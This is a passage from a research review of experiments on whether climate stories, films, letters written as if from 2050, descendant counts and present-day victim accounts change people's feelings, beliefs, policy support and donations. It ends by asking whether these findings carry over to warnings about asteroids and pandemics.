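Page and colleagues think the film worked partly by convincing people that citizens can change policy and partly by motivating them. When they adjusted for both statistically, much of the film's effect on action disappeared. In the follow-up survey, viewers could also give money to groups that lobby on abortion, gun control and free markets. The film seems to have raised those gifts too, though only the increase for the free-market group was statistically significant on its own. This supports the researchers' explanation, because alarm about the climate alone would be unlikely to help free-market lobbyists, but a belief that lobbying is worthwhile might.

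*A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 ways of encouraging Americans to campaign on climate change, in a sample of 31,324 people. The most consistently effective one stressed what people can achieve together and how good it feels to act. It raised some kinds of advocacy by up to 10 percentage points. Earlier research on fear appeals had suggested that frightening messages work better when they tell people what they can do.

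Stories that show only disaster can also suggest the wrong action. Literary Hub's *On the False Promise of Climate Fiction* describes a reader of Karen Russell's "The Ghost Birds", which is set in a future without birds. The story made him want to save money so that his children could buy water and air. Schneider-Mayerson surveyed readers of Bacigalupi's novel *The Water Knife*, in which American states close their borders during a permanent drought. Bacigalupi wanted readers to sympathise with climate migrants, and many did, but one self-described "very liberal" reader became afraid of what migrants might do to him for his water.

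Still, the experiment with Annie's film can't show whether the march's success raised donations. The film also contains a death, a heatwave, fires and floods, and it made people sadder and angrier as well as more hopeful. It had music and professional actors, and the comparison groups saw no other film. George's story also showed someone acting, but in print it had no effect. A better test would compare two versions of Annie's film, one in which the march leads to a law and one in which politicians ignore it. If the second version raised donations just as much, the success would not be the explanation.

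Showing success in a story may also persuade people unfairly. Viewers became more confident that real politicians listen to citizens after watching invented politicians respond to an invented march. Real success can make people relax. Those who only learned about the new law felt happier and more peaceful, and wanted slightly less additional government action.

### A yardstick

*A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the best idea of what an ordinary climate message can do. It tested the ten most-cited messaging strategies on 13,544 Americans, and the journal accepted the plan before the results were known. Six of the strategies changed several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, with little difference between Republicans and Democrats. None raised donations to environmental causes. According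 to ScienceUpFirst's piece of the same title, the most successful messages told people that scientists agree about climate change and warned them about attempts to fake a debate.

A recent University of Geneva meta-analysis of 71 studies with 216,000 people reached a more optimistic conclusion. According to Swissinfo's *Emotions beat facts at promoting climate action, says study*, it found that emotional stories and images motivate people more than scientific evidence does. Publication bias may have inflated that result, but it is less of a risk for a registered report like the one by Voelkel and colleagues. On the other hand, Brosch, one of the Geneva researchers, points out in Sustainability Online's *Emotion can be more effective than scientific information in promoting climate action* that most of the studies exposed people to a message only once.

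Two other recent experiments found, as Voelkel and colleagues did, that stories changed what people thought or felt more than what they did. Banerjee and Momsen (2025) found that climate narratives in an unscientific style changed beliefs more than ones in a scientific style, but neither style nor content significantly changed people's environmental behaviour. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) found that the letters raised readers' empathy for future generations but did not detectably change their policy support or donations.

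The table below sorts the main trials by what they changed. A dash means that there is no separate result.

| What people read or watched | Feeling | Belief | Support or intention | Money or effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two short climate stories | More worry, not detectable after a month | More harm expected, not detectable after a month | – | – |
| *Madam Secretary* episode | – | Rose, often still higher after 7–10 days | – | – |
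| IPCC facts, in print | Sadder, guiltier | – | Rose (d of about 0.2) | No change |
| George's story, in print | No clear change | – | No change | No change |
| George's story, animated | Happier, more hopeful | – | No change | Gifts up from 39p to 47p |
| Annie's march, animated | More motivated, hopeful, sad and angry | More faith in citizens' influence | Slightly more demand for climate policy | Gifts up 19 per cent, more interest in marches, no more emails |
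| Letters from the future | More empathy | – | No change | No change |
| Ten much-cited messages | – | Attitudes up 1 to 4 points | – | No change |

Only two of the six trials or versions that measured donations found an increase, and both used an animated film about someone who takes action. The animation may matter as much as the plot. Choi and colleagues also found that video strengthened the effect of stories on risk perception. Someone with $11,000 to spend on a warning could reasonably choose a short film, but should expect viewers to click or make small donations more readily than they write to politicians.

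### Catastrophes nobody has seen

All these climate trials concern a danger that has already begun. Experiments on catastrophes that nobody alive has experienced are much harder to find. Of the 63 comparisons that Rahmani and colleagues made between a story and no story, 28 were about health and 22 about prejudice. The other subjects they name include gender equality, voting and climate change, but not nuclear war or asteroids. Their search ended in 2020 and left out printed stories, so it may have missed some experiments.

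A few of the studies that Rahmani and colleagues cite come close. Jones and Paris tested whether dystopian films such as *The Hunger Games* affect people's political attitudes and their support for radical action, not whether people expect such a future. Bekalu and colleagues' field experiment on messages for public health emergencies is the closest of these studies to a pandemic warning. Rahmani and colleagues cite it as a case in which a story informed and persuaded people less than plain instruction did. Kruvand and Bryant studied whether a zombie apocalypse could teach people to prepare for a real emergency. Rahmani and colleagues cite them for the view that stories can be too distracting or too subtle to get information across, although people usually enjoy stories more.

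The climate results may not carry over to such dangers. The people who watched Annie's film already accepted that climate change was real, and most were very worried about it, so the film only had to persuade them that acting would help. A film about an asteroid would also have to make the danger credible, and the audiences of *The Day After Tomorrow* in Norwich and Germany left the cinema thinking climate change slightly less likely than before. Annie's viewers could also click on a map of real marches, and there are no such marches about asteroids. A film could show a space agency deflecting an asteroid and then invite viewers to write to their representatives about the budget for finding more, but Annie's film failed to encourage people to write to politicians.

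## Can an imagined or present-day person stand in for a future victim?

A warning about harm decades away can feature an imagined person who will live through it, or a real person whom a smaller version of it has already hurt. Replications found that identified victims attract little or no extra money, so neither substitute is likely to increase donations much. Either could still change what people feel or how likely they think the harm is.

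### Letters from 2050

The fullest test of an invented future person is a trial by Powdthavee and colleagues. They recruited 3,000 American parents with a child aged 15 or under and described two versions of 2050, one in which the public had backed a package of climate policies and one in which it had rejected them. One group read both futures as a bulleted report. A second group read much the same content in letters written as if by an unnamed resident of 2050. A third group gave their child's name, age, gender and location, and received letters written as if by that child as an adult. The language model GPT-4 wrote the letters.

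In the researchers' example, 35-year-old Pat writes to "dad" from Boston. In the good future, Pat got married under trees planted after 2030. In the bad one, Pat got married indoors because the air was polluted, and the forest Pat had hoped to use had burned down in 2039.

The parent's own child may be the best candidate for a substitute victim, because the child is real, the parent loves them, and only the adult of 2050 is imaginary. After reading, parents rated their support for the policies on a seven-point scale. They also chose whether to keep a $0.50 bonus or give it to a tree-planting charity. The table compares the results for the letters and the report, with margins of error in brackets.

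| Outcome | Stranger's letters | Own child's letters |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy with people in 2050 | +0.63 (0.47 to 0.79) | +0.54 (0.37 to 0.71) |
| Support for the policies | −0.01 (−0.20 to 0.18) | −0.05 (−0.25 to 0.14) |
| Proportion who gave the bonus away | +3 points (−2 to 9) | +4 points (−2 to 10) |
| Judged likelihood of the good future | −0.42 (−0.62 to −0.21) | −0.30 (−0.51 to −0.09) |

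Parents felt no more empathy after a letter from their own child than after one from a stranger. The letters also barely changed the parents' fear, hope, guilt or motivation to act.

Parents who scored one point higher on empathy supported climate policies 0.52 points more. If empathy caused that support, the stranger's letters, which raised empathy by 0.63 points, should have raised support by about 0.33 points (0.63 × 0.52), which is well outside the margin of error. The researchers suspect that something cancelled the gain, and point out that the letters made the good future seem less likely. But by their own estimates, that would have lowered support by only about 0.1 points. A simpler explanation is that people who already care about the climate feel more empathy for people in 2050, and that raising empathy for a few minutes doesn't turn anyone else into a supporter.

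It is odd that parents judged the good future less likely, because imagining an event usually makes it seem more likely or makes no difference. Perhaps they found it harder to believe that governments would cut their military budgets to plant forests when a cheerful letter described this as already done. The letters had no reliable effect on how likely the bad future seemed. These comparisons were not preregistered, so they need repeating.

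The trial has two weaknesses. First, all three groups read about the same two futures, so the trial can show that letters did no better than a report, but not whether either raised support. Both may have. Second, the groups were no longer strictly comparable when they were analysed. After checks on attention and data quality, 2,422 parents remained, and the researchers analysed only the 1,654 who had read both futures, as planned. If the 2,422 were evenly split among the groups, about 82 per cent of the report group read both futures, against 64 per cent of those with a stranger's letters and 59 per cent of those with their child's. People who finish two long letters probably care more about the subject than people who don't, which should have made the letters look more effective than they were.

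### Writing instead of reading

Results are more encouraging when people write a letter to the future themselves. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) reports the 63-country climate trial, which compared 11 exercises and messages with a passage of literary text. Writing a letter to a member of a future generation raised support for climate policy by 2.6 points on a 100-point scale (2.0 to 3.2), more than any of the others. It raised support among nearly everyone, including most people who doubted climate change, while the trial's gloomy message lowered support among doubters.

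People who wrote the letter appeared to do less of the trial's on-screen tree-planting task. The exercise may have used up their patience, since the exercises that reduced tree planting were also the longest. When the researchers adjusted for time, five of the other approaches seemed to increase tree planting, but the letter did not.

Writing a letter may well persuade people more than reading one, because writers choose their own reasons and have a particular reader in mind. But the two trials differ in other ways that could explain the gap. A rise of 2.6 points out of 100 is equivalent to about 0.16 on a seven-point scale. The American trial couldn't rule out a rise that large from a stranger's letters, and only just ruled it out for the child's. It had about 500 people in each letter group, while the international trial had about 5,000 in each group. The international trial also compared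 the letter with a text unrelated to the climate. That is an easier test than a comparison with climate facts, which raised policy support on their own in the British trial of George's story.

In an earlier experiment, people who wrote a letter to the future and people who wrote an essay about climate change were both more willing to donate to climate projects than a control group. The effect may come from spending ten minutes writing about the risks, whether or not the writer addresses a future person.

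Real children may represent future victims more effectively than imaginary adults. Powdthavee and colleagues cite an experiment in which parents invested much more in climate action when their own child was watching than when a stranger's child was. A ten-year-old today will probably be alive in 2050, so campaigners can point to real people who might be harmed by a disaster before then. This approach doesn't work for harms that are centuries away, such as those from a slowly melting ice sheet.

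### Counting descendants

Another approach is to give people a number instead of a character. For *Intergenerational altruism and climate policy preferences*, Agneman, Henriks and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,615 Swedish adults. Half of them first learned roughly how many descendants they could expect over the next 250 years, based on the children they had or planned. For example, if someone and all their descendants have two children each, ten generations add up to 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 people. All participants then divided an imaginary stock of resources among people living now and people living in 2100, 2300 and 2500.

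Afterwards they rated four policies that would make flying, food, fuel and clothes more expensive, each with an estimate of the personal cost. The other half rated the policies first. Those who thought about their descendants first supported the policies more, by about 0.4 points on a ten-point scale (d of about 0.15). The effect appeared whether the personal cost was low, medium or high, though it was not significant for the policy on flying alone.

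This effect is small, but the researchers could not detect any effect from the letters from 2050. It may partly reflect a wish to be consistent, since people who have just shared resources with the year 2500 might feel awkward about opposing a fuel tax. The researchers also can't tell whether the number of descendants or the sharing exercise made the difference. Women and non-binary people seemed to account for nearly all of the effect, but the difference between them and men was not quite significant, and the researchers had not planned to test for it.

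People gave the largest share of the resources to the present generation and progressively less to each later one. The best-fitting model has two penalties, one for everyone not yet living and another that grows with time. If this model is right, an invented person from 2050 starts at a disadvantage just by belonging to the future, however well we get to know them.

### A sportsman in North Carolina

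The other substitute is someone who has already suffered. In a 90-second radio story, Richard Mode, an older hunter and fisherman from North Carolina, describes his sadness at what climate change has done to the places he loves. The programme airs on more than 500 American stations. In *Personal Stories Can Change Climate Change Beliefs and Attitudes*, Gustafson, Ballew and colleagues (2020) tested the story on people who are usually hard to persuade.

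In their first experiment, 362 conservatives either heard Mode's story or sorted words. In the second, 581 conservatives and moderates from six south-eastern states heard either Mode's story or an equally long radio story about how fast cheetahs run. All participants answered the same questions about global warming before and after. Mode's listeners ended up more convinced that warming is happening and harmful, by about 0.12 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.21 in the second. The story also made them more worried and compassionate, and the people it moved most tended to change their views most.

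Mode's story seems to have persuaded people mainly about the kind of harm he had suffered himself. In the first experiment, it raised the harm people expected to recreational fishing by 0.44 points on a seven-point scale. It raised the harm they expected to future generations by only 0.04 points, which could easily be chance. In the second experiment, it did raise the harm they expected to future generations, but only by about half as much as the harm they expected to fishing.

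Nobody in these experiments gave money, and the researchers didn't follow up with participants later. They also dropped over a third of the second sample, including people who failed a question about what they had heard, so the results apply to attentive listeners. The most important limitation is that neither comparison group heard anything about the climate, so the gains may have come from the information in the story rather than from Mode.

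A British registered report, *How Affinity With Places Affects the Indirect Experience of Climate Extreme Weather* (Keller, Marsh and colleagues, 2025), is a harder test. Its 972 participants each received one of three articles. Two quoted local people who had lived through a flood, and differed only in whether the flood was in Germany or Madagascar. The third explained how climate change causes floods without mentioning any particular place or person. Participants also decided how much of a £50 voucher, if they won it, they would give to an environmental organisation.

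| Article | Sadness and worry (1–5) | Shame and embarrassment (1–5) | Judged risk to society | Policy support (1–5) | Gift out of £50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood in Germany | 3.47 | 1.65 | 4.04 | 4.01 | £17.3 |
| Flood in Madagascar | 3.49 | 1.94 | 4.05 | 4.05 | £17.5 |
| Floods in general | 3.23 | 2.38 | 4.11 | 4.03 | £17.5 |

Reading about the flood victims left people slightly sadder, and less ashamed, than reading the general article. It made no difference to how dangerous they thought climate change was, which policies they supported or how much they gave. The researchers ran an equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is too small to matter, and the three groups were equivalent on all of these measures. This fits the wider research, in which stories tend to have a larger advantage over no message than over factual messages.

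But Keller and colleagues had told their readers that the articles were fictitious, and some readers said they had calmed themselves by remembering that the flood was invented or far away. Listeners can't dismiss Richard Mode so easily, so a real victim might have been more effective.

### Whose farmers, whose flood?

A present-day person can also put off part of the audience. Hart and Nisbet (2011), in *Boomerang Effects in Science Communication*, recruited 240 adults at shopping malls in rural New York State. Two thirds read a news story about how climate change could expose people who work outdoors to diseases such as West Nile virus. The story included the names and photographs of eight farmers who might be at risk. Every version used the same photographs, but the farmers were said to live either in the readers' own area or in Georgia or France. The remaining third read no story.

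The farmers in the story come unusually close to being identifiable victims of a future risk, since they are particular people with faces, though the disease may never reach them. On average, the story had no effect on support for climate policy, but Democrats who read it became more supportive. Republicans who read about the distant farmers were less supportive than Republicans who read nothing, and those who read about the local farmers changed little. Republicans also identified less with the distant farmers than with the local ones, while Democrats identified with both about equally.

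Each group had only about 80 people, and the average participant leaned slightly Democratic, so the backlash probably rests on a few dozen Republicans. The farmers' location also changed two things at once, how far away they were and how much they seemed like the reader's own people. A later experiment separated the two. For a draft paper, *How Psychological Distance shapes Americans' Climate Change Preferences*, Wang, Tan and Tsai (2025) asked 700 Republicans to imagine five floods each. Every flood had a random combination of these features:

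- in their own county, or in a distant state
- a year from now, or a decade from now
- extremely likely, or slightly likely
- about 100 deaths and 100 injuries, or a handful of injuries
- in areas where many Republicans live, or where many Democrats live

Scenarios of severe floods raised concern and support for climate policies by 3 to 10 percentage points, and scenarios set in Republican areas raised them by 2 to 5 points. Place, time and probability mostly made no reliable difference, except to support for flood defences. An "extremely likely" flood moved people hardly more than a "slightly likely" one, which is worrying for anyone who wants to warn fairly. Participants seem to have responded to who would be hurt and how badly. However, they saw several scenarios in a row, which makes differences easy to notice, and they only gave opinions.

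The evidence from donations doesn't establish that people respond more to victims like themselves, which would be a reason for campaigners to choose a different victim for each audience. *Connecting on climate* (Miniard and colleagues, 2026) described a hypothetical climate victim to 1,248 people and varied the victim's race. Of those who felt similar to the victim, 46.6 per cent donated to a climate organisation, compared with 34.0 per cent of those who felt different. But the researchers couldn't randomly assign how similar people felt, and they warn against treating the link as causal. Generous people may be more likely to feel similar to a stranger.

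### Is distance the obstacle?

Both substitutes rest on the idea that people neglect a danger because it feels remote. Psychologists call this psychological distance and distinguish four kinds: distance in time, in space, between people, and between the certain and the merely possible. Invented letters are meant to make the harm feel closer in time, and a sportsman's story is meant to make it feel closer in all four ways.

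The case for a stand-in assumes that people see the risk as distant, which looks doubtful for climate change. *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* (2023), by van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute, reviews the research and concludes that most people already see climate change as happening here and now, and that those who see it as distant don't necessarily act less. *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'* (2023), a UNSW article about the review, says that images of animals most of us have never encountered make climate change seem abstract and far away.

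Experiments that try to make a risk or its victims feel closer have had modest results at best. Vlasceanu and colleagues tested 11 interventions, and the exercise meant to make climate change feel closer strengthened belief in it the most, by 2.3 points out of 100. It worked even on people who had started out as sceptics, but it also appeared to reduce tree planting. In the trial by Keller and colleagues, British readers felt closer to Germany than to Madagascar, yet said that they cared slightly more about Madagascar and thought it more vulnerable. If concern can fall as closeness rises, making victims feel closer can easily achieve nothing.

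A nearby victim can also be less believable than a distant one. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment in which people in Minnesota read about the effects of climate change on either Minnesotans or Kenyans. Those who read about Kenyans were more willing to donate, and even felt that climate change was less distant. The explanation offered at the time was that Kenyans seemed more plausible victims. People may likewise doubt a campaign that shows a comfortable suburb under water.

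Distance may matter more subtly, by changing what people base their judgement on. In *"Proximising" climate change reconsidered*, Brügger, Morton and Dessai (2016) report two experiments in which people who focused on distant effects relied more on their general scepticism when judging the risk and deciding what to support, while those who focused on nearby effects relied more on fear. A nearby victim would then persuade frightened people but not calm ones, and the average response might not change.

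We can't assume this holds for dangers people have never seen. Climate change may feel close because floods and heatwaves are in the news, but there is nothing like them for a large asteroid impact. Distance could still be an obstacle there, so a present-day person might help more. The obvious candidates are people injured by the 2013 Chelyabinsk meteor explosion or, for a future pandemic, the families of people who died of COVID-19.

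A survivor of a small disaster may be a misleading stand-in for the victims of a much larger one. A woman injured by the Chelyabinsk meteor can show that asteroids hurt people, but she also recovered, and her city is still there. Her audience might judge future impacts by hers, as people on flood plains judged future floods by the worst one they remembered, and conclude that an impact is more likely but less serious than they had thought. A researcher could test this cheaply by showing her story to a randomly chosen half of a sample and asking everyone how likely a large impact is and how many people it would kill.
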